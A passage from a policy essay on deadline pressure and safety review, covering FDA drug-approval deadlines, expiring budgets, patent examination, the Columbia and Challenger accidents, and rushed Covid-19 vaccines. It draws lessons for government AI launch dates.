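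Carpenter admitted leaving out four or five black-box warnings but said the FDA had missed many as well. According to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*, the corrected figures showed that 15% of drugs approved soon before deadlines were withdrawn or given a black-box warning, compared with 5% of the others. The original figures were 14% and 3%.

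On the FDA's list, 13 of the 88 near-deadline drugs (15%) and 23 of the 226 others (10%) had a withdrawal or a black-box warning, counting the four drugs with both only once. The list shows that the two sides had the same rate for near-deadline drugs and disagreed about the comparison group. Eight of the comparison group's 19 black-box warnings were on psychiatric drugs, mostly antidepressants and antipsychotics, and the agency was then adding similar warnings to whole classes of these drugs. A class-wide warning is weak evidence about how carefully anyone reviewed one drug. Without those eight, the comparison group's rate of new warnings would fall from 8.4% to about 5%. A fair count might also exclude Avandia and Actos for the same reason, since these two near-deadline diabetes drugs received their warnings on the same day.

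The 2012 study covered 337 drugs and more kinds of safety problem. Carpenter and colleagues adjusted for the disease, the drug's priority status and novelty, the company's experience and the year of application. Near-deadline drugs had 6.9 times the odds of a safety withdrawal and 3.3 times the odds of a new black-box warning. These estimates are also imprecise, since their standard errors imply ranges of roughly 1.5 to 32 and 1.2 to 8.7. Near-deadline drugs also had more safety alerts. Companies more often discontinued some of these drugs' dosage forms, but that difference was not statistically significant.

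### What reviewers may have skipped

When FDA reviewers approve a drug, they also settle the dose, the warnings and which patients should not take it, and they usually finish the label last. A rushed reviewer could correctly approve a drug and still give doctors poor instructions for using it. In a 2003 survey by government inspectors, some FDA staff raised concerns about too little time for debate and a rush to finish labels.

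Carpenter and colleagues looked for signs of this in the use of advisory committees, the outside experts the agency consults on difficult drugs. Of 26 committee meetings on new drugs in 2008, all covered the label, only two of them briefly. Among drugs approved between 1986 and 2006, those with a deadline were significantly less likely to go before a committee than those without one. Drugs approved near their deadlines were also less likely to go before a committee than drugs approved at other times, but this difference was statistically significant in only one of two models.

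Committee meetings became rarer, but the evidence does not show that a shortage of time was the reason. Skipping a meeting for that reason would be corner-cutting if the committee might have found a danger. However, an agency with more reviewers might need less outside advice, and the researchers described this part of their work as preliminary.

### The critics' reply

In *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli objected that the 2012 study omitted obvious confounders and that its data contained clear errors. After they cleaned the data and added the confounders, the link between deadlines and later safety problems was neither robust nor statistically significant.

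How hard a drug is to evaluate is a likely confounder. Reviewers may approve the easy cases early and argue over the doubtful ones until time runs out. Drugs approved near the deadline would then do worse even if nobody hurried, and drugs approved after it should do worse still, unless the extra review time made them safer. The FDA's list doesn't settle the matter. Four of the six withdrawn drugs in the comparison group had gone through two or three rounds of review, so longer review did not prevent their withdrawal.

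FDA staff also examined the question in newer drugs. Schick, Miller and colleagues (2017) used an internal database of 219 drugs, submitted from late 1997 and launched before the end of 2009, for *Evaluation of Pre-marketing Factors to Predict Post-marketing Boxed Warnings and Safety Withdrawals*. By July 2016, 11 had left the market for safety reasons and 30 had received new black-box warnings. The timing of approval within the review period did not predict either outcome. Drugs with priority status were 3.5 times as likely to receive a new warning, but the researchers pointed out that doctors accept more risk from drugs for serious diseases, as Mezher reported in *FDA Officials* (2017). They concluded that reviewers might be unable to foresee such problems from the data they have. If so, another month of review would not have helped reviewers foresee them.

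A further study, by Downing and colleagues, who belonged to neither side of the dispute, found a moderate effect. They followed 222 new drugs for a median of 11.7 years and counted the FDA's safety communications as well as withdrawals and black-box warnings. This gave them 123 events, about three times as many as the FDA team had. Events were 1.9 times as frequent among drugs approved near the deadline, according to the abstract in PCOM Library's *Many Drugs Face Safety Issues After FDA Approval*. Drugs that the agency reviewed in under 200 days had fewer events, so a quick review was not in itself a sign of safety problems.

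| Study | Outcome | Near-deadline drugs compared with others | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008 | Safety withdrawal | 5.5 times the odds | 1.3 to 27.8 |
| | New black-box warning | 4.4 times the odds | 1.2 to 20.5 |
| FDA data, 2008 | Safety withdrawal | 5.7% against 2.7% | p = 0.19 |
| | New black-box warning | 11.4% against 8.4% | p = 0.395 |
| Carpenter and colleagues, 2012 | Safety withdrawal | 6.9 times the odds | About 1.5 to 32 |
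| | New black-box warning | 3.3 times the odds | About 1.2 to 8.7 |
| Schick, Miller and colleagues, 2017 | Either | No association | 219 drugs |
| Downing and colleagues, in PCOM Library | Any of three safety events | 1.9 times the rate | 1.19 to 3.05 |

The shift in timing is beyond serious doubt. The safety effect is more likely real than not, but the early estimates were probably too large. The FDA's own percentages and the Downing study are both consistent with an increase of up to about a doubling, and a study with 30 new warnings could easily miss an effect of that size. An effect on safety communications is less alarming than the same effect on withdrawals, because many communications concern smaller risks.

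### Informal deadlines at the end of the year

Regulators also hurry before dates that are not official deadlines. In *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, Cohen, Gurun and Li (2020) studied over 8,000 drug approvals from the United States, Europe, Japan, China and South Korea, mostly since 1980. December accounted for 18.6% of them, more than twice what it would have if approvals were spread evenly across the year. Approvals also rose in the last ten days of each month.

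The formal time limits differ between these countries, so they cannot explain a shared December peak. A quota tied to the American budget year would produce a peak in September. Cohen and colleagues attribute the surges to "desk-clearing", the wish to finish pending work before a natural break. Approvals also rose in the week before Thanksgiving in the United States, but not in the other countries. In China, Japan and South Korea, they rose before the Lunar New Year. The rise in Japan is unexpected, because the country has celebrated New Year on 1 January since 1873.

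Drugs approved in December later had about 20% more reports of adverse effects than other drugs approved that year for the same disease. This estimate is more certain for the European Union than for the United States, where it falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Drugs approved in the last days of a month also had more reports, by a similar margin in the United States and a smaller one in Europe. The December excess was larger in years when regulators left more approvals until that month. In the United States, a rise of nine percentage points in December's share of approvals was associated with 10% more reports per December drug.

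Cohen and colleagues tested two other explanations. If regulators saved difficult drugs for the end of the year, December drugs should be more novel, but they were no more likely to have a new chemical structure or a new biological target. If companies with risky drugs timed their applications to get a hasty December review, drugs due for a decision in December should be more dangerous, but they were not. The second test is more persuasive because it uses the date a decision was due rather than the date a possibly troubled review ended.

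They also estimated the number of deaths. In an average year, the United States and the European Union approved 77 drugs in December, and a typical drug from another month had about 1,200 adverse reports. A 20% excess therefore comes to roughly 18,500 additional reports a year. About 7.6% of reports in the American data involved a death, which gives about 1,400 deaths a year. Other assumptions raised the estimate to as many as 9,000. I would not rely on either number, because a report records only a suspicion that a drug caused harm. Popular drugs also attract more reports than rarely used ones, although adjusting for the size of the American market did not remove the effect.

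More adverse effects do not prove that faster approval was a mistake. If regulators are usually too cautious, a hasty December approval may help more patients than it harms. But that would be a reason to relax the standard all year, not just before Christmas. Cohen and colleagues suggest limiting how many drugs an agency may approve in a month, or holding year-end approvals for a second look in January.

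### Money that expires in September

American agencies generally lose any money they have not committed by 30 September. Liebman and Mahoney (2017) found in *Do Expiring Budgets Lead to Wasteful Year-End Spending?* that federal contract spending in the last week of the budget year was 4.9 times the weekly average for the rest of the year. Their data covered 14.6 million purchases, worth $2.6 trillion, between 2004 and 2009.

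To see whether the late contracts were worse, Liebman and Mahoney used official ratings of 686 large information technology projects, which combined the judgement of each agency's chief information officer with data on cost and schedule. According to the American Economic Association's *Use it or lose it* (2017), 25.8% of projects from the last week of the fiscal year received one of the two lowest scores, compared with 3.0% from the rest of the year. In the 2013 version of their paper, Liebman and Mahoney estimated that the odds of a lower score were 2.2 to 5.6 times as high for last-week projects, depending on the calculation.

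The average rating could fall in September even if staff reviewed every project thoroughly. In their model, a careful agency saves money early in the year in case of an emergency. If none comes, the agency spends the savings in September on projects it had earlier thought too weak to fund, and these lower the average. Staff may also have less time for each contract when so many arrive together, and the ratings don't separate the two effects.

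The Justice Department, which may carry unspent technology money into the next year, had neither the September surge in technology spending nor the drop in quality seen at other agencies. This is only one agency with few contracts, but the difference is what one would expect if the expiry date caused both problems. In the model, a grace period of just three months would give agencies almost three-quarters of the benefit of a full carry-over. A short extension can help this much because it lets an agency avoid its worst choices.

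### Less time for each patent

Michael Frakes and Melissa Wasserman studied routine time pressure in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?* (2017). The US patent office gives examiners a set number of hours for each application and reduces that allowance as they are promoted. Frakes and Wasserman followed individual examiners through successive promotions. With less time per application, the same examiners reviewed applications less thoroughly and granted more of them, and the additional patents were of below-average quality.

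The study compares each examiner's decisions with their own earlier ones, so differences in character or talent between examiners cannot explain the result. Experience is also an unlikely explanation. A practised examiner needs less searching to recognise a good application, but experience should improve decisions, and the additional patents were worse. The office also pushed examiners towards approval, though nobody asked them to approve more, because rejecting an application requires finding and explaining a reason, while granting one takes less work.

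In *Procrastination in the Workplace* (2016), Frakes and Wasserman also studied actual due dates at the patent office and found a milder effect. Examiners finished nearly half of their first reports on applications right before the deadline. The rushed reports mostly led to more rounds of correction, so the main harm was delay. An agency can tolerate a hasty first review if a second one follows before anybody relies on the result.

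### Why errors take longer to show than delays

An agency knows right away when it misses a deadline, but it can take years to learn that it approved a drug too soon. The FDA reports each year on whether it meets its goals for review times, and in its report for the 2025 budget year it was meeting or exceeding eight of the ten. It can't report how many drugs it approved too soon, because nobody knows yet. In the Downing study, the median time from approval to the first safety event was 4.2 years. The osteoporosis drug Evista, approved near its deadline in December 1997, received its black-box warning in September 2007.

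Some errors go unnoticed. Vioxx raised the risk of heart attacks, but these are common among older people anyway, so a doctor who saw one patient have a heart attack while taking the drug had little reason to suspect it. If a ministry's AI assistant wrongly turns away a claimant, that person may not apply, and there will be no complaint to count. Such harm can be detected only by comparing many users with similar people who did not use the system.

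Officials therefore have a more immediate and certain reason to be punctual than to be careful. The multitask model predicts that they will put their effort into work their leaders can measure. Cohen and colleagues add that regulators get little credit for rejecting a drug, because nobody can identify the patients saved by the rejection, while the drug's maker will complain at once.

Governments could try to correct the imbalance by counting harms as strictly as delays. China tried something like this in 2004, when the central government set yearly "death ceilings" for accidents in each province. Officials whose province exceeded a ceiling risked their promotion. In *The Distortionary Effects of Incentives in Government* (2017), Raymond Fisman and Yongxiang Wang found that the number of provinces reporting a given death toll dropped sharply just above the ceiling. Officials could not have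 controlled the total so exactly by preventing accidents alone. More likely, some stopped recording deaths once they were close to the limit.

The ceilings may also have saved lives. Provinces that extended the incentives to city officials reported larger falls in accidental deaths, but the people reporting had a reason to understate the deaths. A ministry that promised a maximum number of AI incidents by a given year would face the same problem, and probably a worse one, because an AI system's wrong answers are easier to hide than deaths.

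Political dates can also make officials more careful for a while. Huihua Nie, Minjie Jiang and Xianghong Wang found in *The Impact of Political Cycle* (2013) that Chinese coal mines had fewer accidents and deaths during the annual meetings of provincial legislatures, when a disaster would be especially embarrassing. Officials wanted to avoid bad news on those dates, and they could do so by slowing production. On a launch date they want a working system, which slowing down would delay. Pressure on mines to produce was strongest where the officials who supervised them also benefited from the coal. In *Decentralization, Collusion, and Coal Mine Deaths* (2017), Ruixue Jia and Nie found higher death rates in large state mines when provinces, rather than the central government, oversaw safety.

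### How far a national promise resembles a routine deadline

FDA reviewers who have doubts about a drug can still meet their deadline by rejecting it or sending the application back for more data. Most AI delivery dates, including the one the FDA later set for its own AI tool, can be met only by launching the system. An official with doubts about a system must therefore either approve it or miss the date, so the pressure to approve should be stronger than it was for drugs.

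Drug reviewers also start with much more evidence. Human trials commonly last five to ten years, and about nine in ten candidates fail before approval. The deadline shortens only the last check on a drug that has already passed the others. A national AI project may have no comparable earlier trials, so a deadline can cut a larger share of the system's total testing.

Routine deadlines are easier to prepare for. The 1992 law funded reviewers as well as setting time limits, and the staff of the FDA's drug centre grew from 1,041 in 1981 to 2,395 in 2005. In *Black Box Warnings and Drug Safety*, Begosh, Goldsmith and colleagues found no significant difference in the rate of black-box warnings between drugs approved before and after the law. This may be because drugs approved near a deadline became riskier while the additional staff made the rest safer. A government that announces a launch date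 without hiring testers has no added staff to offset the time pressure.

A single deadline is in some ways easier to manage than many. A minister can assign the best testers to one project but not to every case an agency handles in a year, and can postpone one launch without disrupting the rest of the agency's work. But the FDA could miss one deadline in ten without penalty, and the public would be much more likely to notice a national project missing its only deadline than the FDA missing the deadline for a particular drug.

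The AI deadlines most like those in these studies are the ones that recur or apply to many projects. The Pentagon's 30-day limit for new models works like the deadline for a drug review. The Emirati target of 50% could work more like an expiring budget, since an office short of its share in early 2028 might add whatever projects it can find, including ones it had rejected. In both cases, investigators could eventually compare late approvals with early ones, which they can't do with a single launch.

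## What accident investigations found in state projects with fixed dates

Statistics on thousands of drugs or contracts can show that decisions made near a deadline turn out worse, but not what the decision-makers knew or discussed. Accident investigators can often find this out because they study a single event, read internal e-mails and question the people involved.

The space shuttle Columbia is the best-documented case. It broke up over Texas on 1 February 2003, killing all seven astronauts. Shortly after launch 16 days earlier, a piece of insulating foam had come off the fuel tank and made a hole in the left wing. During the descent, hot air entered the hole and melted the wing from the inside. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) covers both the foam and the determination of NASA's leaders to keep the launch date of a different flight, then more than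 a year away.

### How 19 February 2004 became the date

In early 2001, the International Space Station was $4 billion over budget. The new Bush administration limited the American part to a reduced design called "US Core Complete". Its last piece was Node 2, a module to which Europe and Japan would attach their laboratories. To save money, a task force proposed flying the shuttle only four times a year, and NASA's shuttle office calculated that at that rate Node 2 could launch by 19 February 2004.

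The chairman of the task force also proposed a test of NASA's credibility. The government would review the station's progress in autumn 2003 and, if it was unsatisfactory, would build nothing beyond the reduced design. Sean O'Keefe, then deputy director of the White House budget office, told Congress that the administration would do this. A week later, President Bush nominated O'Keefe to run NASA. The deadline was therefore binding, because it had a scheduled review, a consequence for unsatisfactory progress, and the support of the man nominated to lead the agency.

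NASA managers thought 19 February 2004 was a realistic launch date for Node 2 when they approved it, and they assumed they could postpone it if necessary. But the date soon became the main measure of their work. Each month, the heads of the shuttle and station programmes told O'Keefe how many spare days remained, and this usually took up more than half of their slides. Headquarters sent managers a screensaver that counted down to the launch date. Employees found it funny because they did not believe NASA could launch on time.

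In the summer of 2002, technical problems found during maintenance of another shuttle, Discovery, grounded the whole fleet. By late summer, NASA needed to launch ten flights in less than 16 months to meet its date for Node 2. In September, managers rescheduled several earlier flights but kept the Node 2 date. They also decided to refit Columbia for a station flight as soon as it returned from its next mission, a science flight called STS-107. Although STS-107 was not going to the station, a delay to it would now also have threatened the Node 2 date.

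By December, the shuttle programme expected to be up to 45 days late. A slide for O'Keefe put the most probable launch date between 19 March and 19 April 2004 but still listed the target as "2/19/04".

### What managers cut to save days

The December slides are the best evidence in the case because managers made them before the accident and listed in them what they had done to recover lost time. The table compares those measures with two others that the board inferred were linked to the schedule.

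| What managers did | Evidence that the date was the reason | Effect on safety review |
|---|---|---|
| Reduced the shuttle's structural inspection requirements | Shuttle manager's slide | Less inspection |
| Moved a structural inspection of the shuttle Atlantis to its ninth flight | Shuttle manager's slide | Later inspection |
| Reduced the testing of Node 2 at Kennedy Space Center | Station manager's slide | Less testing |
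| Did leak checks and other final tasks in parallel | Station manager's slide | Same checks, with less time to repeat them |
| Planned holiday work and a third shift | Both managers' slides | No direct reduction, but a risk of tired staff |
| Let the certifications of seven flight controllers lapse | Board's inference | No up-to-date check of their skills |
| Allowed flights to continue before anyone had explained a foam loss | Board's inference | Two launches before the explanation was due |

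Some of these measures, such as the parallel checks, were probably harmless, and an inspection can be stricter than necessary. But the slides list the days gained and include no safety argument for reducing tests and inspections. The board also found that NASA was skipping or deferring some tests it had previously called required.

These entries are strong evidence that a politically important date can reduce testing. They do not explain the loss of Columbia, because Node 2 was still on the ground and the board did not trace the accident to a missed structural inspection. The foam decision had much more to do with the accident, but no document shows that managers made it because of the date.

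### How NASA came to fly with the foam problem

NASA's design rules did not allow the shuttle's fuel tank to shed foam, but it did on most flights. Some of the largest pieces came from the left "bipod ramp", a piece of foam shaped by hand near where the shuttle was attached to the tank. On 7 October 2002, during flight STS-112, a piece of this ramp measuring 4 by 5 by 12 inches hit one of the booster rockets and left a dent three inches deep.

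When NASA declared such an event an "In-Flight Anomaly", a named part of the agency had to solve the problem, or prove that it did not threaten the shuttle or crew, before the next launch. NASA had done this every previous time it noticed that the ramp had lost foam, and its photo analysts recommended doing so again.

A board chaired by the shuttle programme manager, Ron Dittemore, instead assigned the tank's managers an "action", a less serious category, and asked them to report on the cause by 5 December. The next shuttle, STS-113, was due to fly on 10 November, so NASA could launch it before the cause was explained, which the usual category would not have allowed. The report's due date later slipped until after STS-107 as well.

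On 31 October, managers met to decide whether STS-113 was ready. The tank project's manager told them that foam had never been a "safety of flight" issue and, incorrectly, that the ramp's design had not changed. NASA's safety office put the chance of no foam loss from the same area at 99%, but its calculation left out three known losses and counted flights without usable pictures as flights without losses. The accident board later found seven losses in 72 flights with good pictures, or about 10%. NASA's head of safety questioned the reasoning, and the managers changed the description of the foam from "not a safety-of-flight issue" to an "accepted risk". They then approved the flight.

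NASA's rules required managers to discuss unresolved anomalies before a launch, but not unresolved actions. The October foam loss had been classed as an action, so managers did not have to discuss it, and the readiness documents for STS-107 did not mention it. Columbia took off on 16 January 2003, and foam from the same ramp hit its wing 82 seconds later.

Engineers saw the impact on film the next day. They asked three times for pictures of the wing in orbit, but managers declined to obtain them. Without pictures, the engineers estimated the damage with a computer model that NASA had tested only on much smaller debris. The piece that hit Columbia was about 400 times larger by volume. Linda Ham, who led the mission's management team, was also responsible for preparing the next flight, STS-114. The board found that most of her questions about the foam concerned that flight. In an e-mail to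 Dittemore on 21 January, she called the October argument for flying "lousy". She had attended the October meeting but had not challenged the argument there.

### Was the date the reason?

The timing suggests that schedule pressure influenced the classification. This was the first known loss from the ramp that NASA had put in the milder category, and the schedule had almost no spare time left. Declaring an anomaly could have delayed STS-113 and then every later flight up to Node 2.

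The Node 2 date is not the only explanation. NASA had begun to treat foam as a routine maintenance problem about ten years earlier. In 1992, it launched a flight before resolving the previous flight's debris anomaly, and later that year it closed another anomaly as an "accepted flight risk". Nobody had yet chosen the Node 2 date, so it cannot explain these decisions. NASA had also cut the shuttle's budget and workforce by more than 40% over the previous decade, which left fewer people to investigate such problems.

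Managers had another reason to launch STS-113 on time, because it was due to bring home a station crew who would otherwise have exceeded the agreed limit of 180 days in orbit. But managers were willing to relax that limit when it conflicted with the Node 2 date. NASA was already planning stays of 205 days or more for later crews to keep to the assembly schedule, so the limit is a weaker explanation than it seems.

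In 2002, NASA grounded the fleet to deal with problems that its managers considered dangerous, which used up much of its spare time. The board judged that it had handled those problems well. The grounding is the strongest evidence that the date did not make managers recklessly ignore every hazard. More likely, the date discouraged them from looking again at a hazard they had already decided was minor, since a thorough investigation would have taken weeks they did not have.

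### Why managers and engineers disagreed about pressure

Several senior managers told the Columbia Accident Investigation Board that they had put no undue pressure on anyone to meet the date. The board's chairman, Admiral Harold Gehman, said in the hearing record *The Columbia Accident Investigation Board Report* (House Committee on Science, 2003) that every senior manager denied there had been schedule pressure, while every project worker reported it. The board believed the workers, some of whom had worried that the schedule might compromise safety.

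After an accident, managers had reason to play down the pressure they had applied, since they could be blamed for it, and workers had reason to overstate it, since it could excuse their own mistakes. But both groups may have been sincere. Cowing (2003), in *NASA Responds to the Columbia Accident Report*, described NASA's habit of working towards a date that people increasingly doubted and postponing it only when something made it impossible to meet. A manager who expects to postpone the date may not regard it as pressure, but the engineers still have to plan their tests to meet it.

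NASA's culture made it harder for doubts to reach its leaders. Workers told the board that colleagues who found an extra day in the schedule were praised, and that nobody wanted to be the one to say they could not meet the date. The slides O'Keefe received warned of a delay, but they also included a promise to keep trying. They did not show how much risk all the small time savings had added in total.

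The Columbia Accident Investigation Board was more certain that schedule pressure existed than that it changed the foam decision. The board wrote that the focus on the date influenced many decisions, but only that it "may have begun to influence" the handling of the October foam loss. In its executive summary, it listed schedule pressures among the roots of the accident's organisational causes, alongside tight budgets, changing priorities and the original compromises in the shuttle's design. Gehman told the House Committee on Science that the board was not suggesting that schedule pressure caused the accident. Major General Kenneth Hess, another board member, said the circumstantial evidence made it look as if the pressure had influenced decisions before and during the flight.

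The board recommended that NASA regularly check whether the additional risk taken to meet a deadline was understood and acceptable. It did not ask the agency to give up deadlines. It also wanted an engineering authority with no responsibility for cost or schedule to decide on all waivers of technical requirements. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model supports the same separation of tasks. Node 2 finally flew in October 2007.

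### Challenger and the target of 24 flights a year

NASA had also lost the shuttle Challenger, on 28 January 1986. Rubber seals called O-rings failed in a joint of one of its booster rockets, hot gas escaped, and all seven people on board died. In this case, the pressure came mainly from a target number of flights.

NASA originally planned up to 60 flights a year, according to the GAO, the auditing office of the US Congress. By 1985, it had lowered the goal to 24 a year by 1990. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found that NASA had not provided the resources to reach that goal. Even the nine flights of 1985 strained the system, and NASA probably could not have flown the 15 planned for 1986. The Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1986) reported that, after the accident, the National Research Council advised NASA to schedule no more than 11 to 13 flights a year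 with four shuttles, about half the earlier goal.

The commission found many signs of strain. Some contract employees at Kennedy Space Center worked 72 hours a week or more. Three weeks before the accident, another shuttle lost liquid oxygen less than five minutes before its planned launch. Investigators considered the incident serious and named fatigue and shift work as major factors. NASA's two simulators could train crews for at most 12 to 15 flights a year. The astronaut Henry Hartsfield said that somebody would soon have had to delay a launch because the crew was not ready.

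None of these problems caused the joint to fail. The most important safety review was a telephone conference on the evening before the launch. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, recommended waiting because they feared that cold weather would stop the O-rings from sealing. NASA managers objected, and one of them, Lawrence Mulloy, asked whether Thiokol wanted to wait until April. Thiokol's managers then overruled their engineers. NASA normally required engineers to show that a launch was safe, but that evening they had to show that it was unsafe. None of the 34 participants told NASA's most senior managers about the engineers' objection.

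Mulloy's remark is direct evidence that a manager was thinking about delay, but it does not show that the goal of 24 flights a year was the deciding factor. A manager with a less ambitious target might also have resisted a new temperature limit just before a launch.

Official investigators disagreed about how much the target mattered. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (the Rogers Commission) wrote that the need to launch often and on time "may occasionally have obscured engineering concerns", and it discussed these pressures in a separate chapter from the accident's cause and contributing cause. The House Committee on Science and Technology's *Investigation of the Challenger Accident* (1986) concluded that the drive for 24 flights "directly contributed to unsafe launch operations", and it accepted that Congress had helped create the pressure. But the committee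 considered poor technical decisions over several years the more fundamental problem.

Those technical decisions link the target to the accident more convincingly than the telephone conference does. Engineers at NASA and Thiokol had recognised the problem with the joints early enough to replace them, and managers at all levels had information about it. NASA chose a 27-month repair programme and continued to fly in the meantime. Grounding the fleet until the repairs were complete would have made the flight targets impossible to meet. The House committee found that the agency had put schedules and costs ahead of safety.

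The sociologist Diane Vaughan offered a different explanation, which she called the "normalization of deviance". *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* summarises it as a gradual process in which people redefine abnormal events as normal. The O-rings were not designed to erode, but when some did and the shuttle still landed safely, engineers concluded that a little erosion was acceptable. Later, they accepted slightly more. On this account, the managers who approved Challenger's launch followed NASA's procedures and did not knowingly gamble with the crew's lives, but they relied on a standard that had weakened over several years.

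If Vaughan is right, managers who are asked whether they traded safety for speed will often honestly say no. But deadlines could still have an effect under her explanation, and she included pressure to produce among the features of NASA's culture. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Rogers Commission, thought the schedule itself could weaken safety standards. He wrote that when engineers could not meet strict criteria in time, NASA subtly changed the criteria so that the shuttle could fly.

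The later history of the foam supports both accounts. Vaughan's explains why NASA had come to worry less about foam long before it set a date for Node 2. Feynman's better fits October 2002, when managers dropped an established procedure just as they ran out of time. The Columbia board also found that the two accidents had similar causes, but Vaughan wrote most of the chapter that compares them, so this finding is not independent support for her theory.

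### Chernobyl, Soyuz 1 and Wenzhou

Accounts of dangerous deadlines often cite three other state projects. In each, the evidence that safety work was inadequate is much stronger than the evidence that a deadline was the reason.

Unit 4 of the Chernobyl nuclear power station exploded on 26 April 1986 during a test of its emergency power supply. Engineers hoped that if the station lost outside power, a turbine could keep the cooling pumps running as it slowed down, until the diesel generators started. Attempts to demonstrate this at the station in 1982, 1984 and 1985 had failed. Unit 4 had been supplying electricity since December 1983, so it entered service before anyone had shown that this safety feature worked. The station's managers must have known this, because they were still trying to complete the test.

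The claim that officials accepted the unit to meet a year-end target is less certain. The Soviet biologist Zhores Medvedev argued in *The Legacy of Chernobyl* (1990) that workers and officials would have lost bonuses if the station's director had not signed before the end of 1983. This is plausible because Soviet economic plans ran by calendar year, but it only suggests a motive for signing and doesn't document the director's actual reason.

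The unfinished test only partly explains the explosion. In its 1992 report *INSAG-7*, the International Atomic Energy Agency's safety advisory group put much of the blame on the reactor's design. Under some conditions, inserting the control rods could briefly increase the reactor's power instead of reducing it. Specialists had observed this at another Soviet station in 1983. Completing the turbine test on time would have removed the reason for the 1986 experiment, but the reactor would still have had this flaw.

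The Soviet cosmonaut Vladimir Komarov died on 24 April 1967, three months after the Apollo 1 fire, when the parachutes of Soyuz 1 failed. Officials had approved his launch without waiting for a fully successful uncrewed flight, though they knew the results of the earlier tests. The first spacecraft lost proper control in orbit, a second launch attempt ended in an explosion on the pad, and another spacecraft burned a hole in its heat shield and sank through the ice after landing. Nikolai Kamanin, who was in charge of training the cosmonauts, recorded his doubts in a diary at the time.

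The evidence that leaders rushed the flight to meet an anniversary is weaker. Later accounts describe leaders who wanted a triumph for May Day, or for the fiftieth anniversary of the Russian Revolution that November. In the most dramatic story, Komarov's fellow cosmonaut Yuri Gagarin tried to send the leadership a memo listing 203 faults. That story depends on what a former KGB officer remembered some thirty years later, and historians have questioned it. The race with the United States to reach the Moon could have produced the same haste without any anniversary. One more test also might not have saved Komarov, since the parachute had worked on the last uncrewed flight.

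On 23 July 2011, a Chinese high-speed train ran into another near Wenzhou, killing 40 people. Lightning had damaged signalling equipment, which then showed an occupied section of track as clear. The State Council's inquiry, published that December, found serious flaws in the equipment's design. It also criticised the state company that had developed the equipment and the Railway Ministry, which had not checked it properly before allowing its use. The inquiry held 54 people responsible.

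The lax approval is well documented. The inquiry's summary of the causes lists the faulty design, the inadequate checks and the poor response after the lightning strike, but does not mention an opening date. China was expanding its high-speed network very quickly at the time, so haste may have contributed. But the ministry was responsible for both building railways and approving their equipment, and that conflict of interest could have weakened its checks even on a relaxed schedule.

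### Why disasters are a misleading sample

Schedule pressure is common in large projects, so investigators will often find it after an accident even if it did no harm. Suppose that 80 of 100 projects have tight deadlines and five of the 100 end in disaster. Even if tight deadlines make no difference, about four of the five disasters will involve one. To learn whether the deadlines mattered, an investigator would have to compare the disaster rate of the 80 projects with that of the other 20, instead of studying only the disasters.

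Hindsight is a further problem, because warnings are easy to pick out once the outcome is known. Gehman told the House Committee on Science that several expert panels had examined the shuttle before 2003 without recognising the danger from foam. But the committee's chairman, Sherwood Boehlert, said this was "not even close" to a case in which the problems were visible only afterwards.

Boehlert was right about at least part of the argument for flying. Managers knew that foam had come off the left ramp on four earlier flights, including the one in October 2002, and they took the safe return of all four shuttles as evidence that the foam was harmless. But anyone could have calculated that month that even if one such loss in four were enough to destroy a shuttle, there would still be a 32% chance of four safe returns in a row.

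Investigators can reduce the effect of hindsight by looking for dangers that have not yet caused an accident. Gehman thought it unfair to criticise NASA for the foam alone, so the board searched for other hazards that the agency had decided to tolerate and found about half a dozen. One concerned the testing of "bolt catchers", the devices that trap pieces of the bolts holding the boosters to the tank. Boehlert added that NASA was flying with more than 3,200 waivers and had not reviewed over 1,000 of them in more than ten years. Waivers that old predate the 2001 choice of a fixed date, but that date could have led to the reduced tests and inspections on the December slides, because managers recorded them as ways to save time before anyone knew that Columbia would be lost.

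## State programmes compared: when reviewers held and when they gave way

Accident investigators study projects that failed, so they seldom encounter reviewers who refused to hurry. Comparing programmes under similar pressure helps to find some of them. In 2020, leaders in India, Russia and the United States all wanted a Covid-19 vaccine early, and their reviewers responded differently. NASA kept its deadline for landing on the Moon after a fatal fire, but changed how it reviewed its spacecraft considerably. Two American programmes, a missile defence system and the insurance website HealthCare.gov, went into service with important tests unfinished.

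### India's Independence Day vaccine

On 2 July 2020, Balram Bhargava, head of the Indian Council of Medical Research, wrote to doctors at 12 hospitals that were about to test the vaccine Covaxin. The council, the Indian government's main medical research body, had developed Covaxin with the company Bharat Biotech. Bhargava wanted the vaccine ready for public use by 15 August, India's Independence Day, although no hospital had yet enrolled a volunteer. Science Chronicle's *ICMR threatens principal investigators to complete COVID-19 vaccine trial by August 15* (2020) quotes his letter at length. He told the hospitals to start enrolling by 7 July and warned that non-compliance would be "viewed very seriously".

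Hospitals could not have met this date by working faster. Volunteers were to receive a second dose 14 days after the first, and by Science Chronicle's reading of the trial's registry entry, a safety board needed results up to day 28 before the next phase could begin. Even if doctors had injected every first-phase volunteer on 7 July, the second phase could not have started before 4 August, and its volunteers would have been due their second dose three days after the planned public launch. The whole trial was registered to take 15 months.

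Doctors and scientists objected at once. A member of the ethics panel at the All India Institute of Medical Sciences, one of the 12 sites, told the *BMJ* that fixing a launch date before the trial began was inconsistent with scientific rigour (*Covid-19*, 2020). The panel had not yet approved the trial. The Indian Academy of Sciences warned that a hasty solution could cause long-term harm. On 4 July, ICMR (2020) said in a press release that Bhargava had meant only to "cut unnecessary red tape, without bypassing any necessary process". The press release did not mention 15 August, and there was no launch that day.

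The council's retreat is weaker evidence of the reviewers' strength than it looks. The council could hardly have kept its date whatever the reviewers did, because that would have meant giving the public a vaccine still in its first trials. But the hospitals did have real power, because no site could enrol volunteers without its ethics panel's approval.

### Russia registers first and tests later

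On 11 August 2020, President Vladimir Putin announced that Russia had registered the world's first Covid-19 vaccine, Sputnik V. Its developer, the Gamaleya institute, had tested it on 76 people and had published no results. The large trial to test whether the vaccine prevented illness began enrolling on 7 September, according to Baraniuk's *BMJ* review, *Covid-19*.

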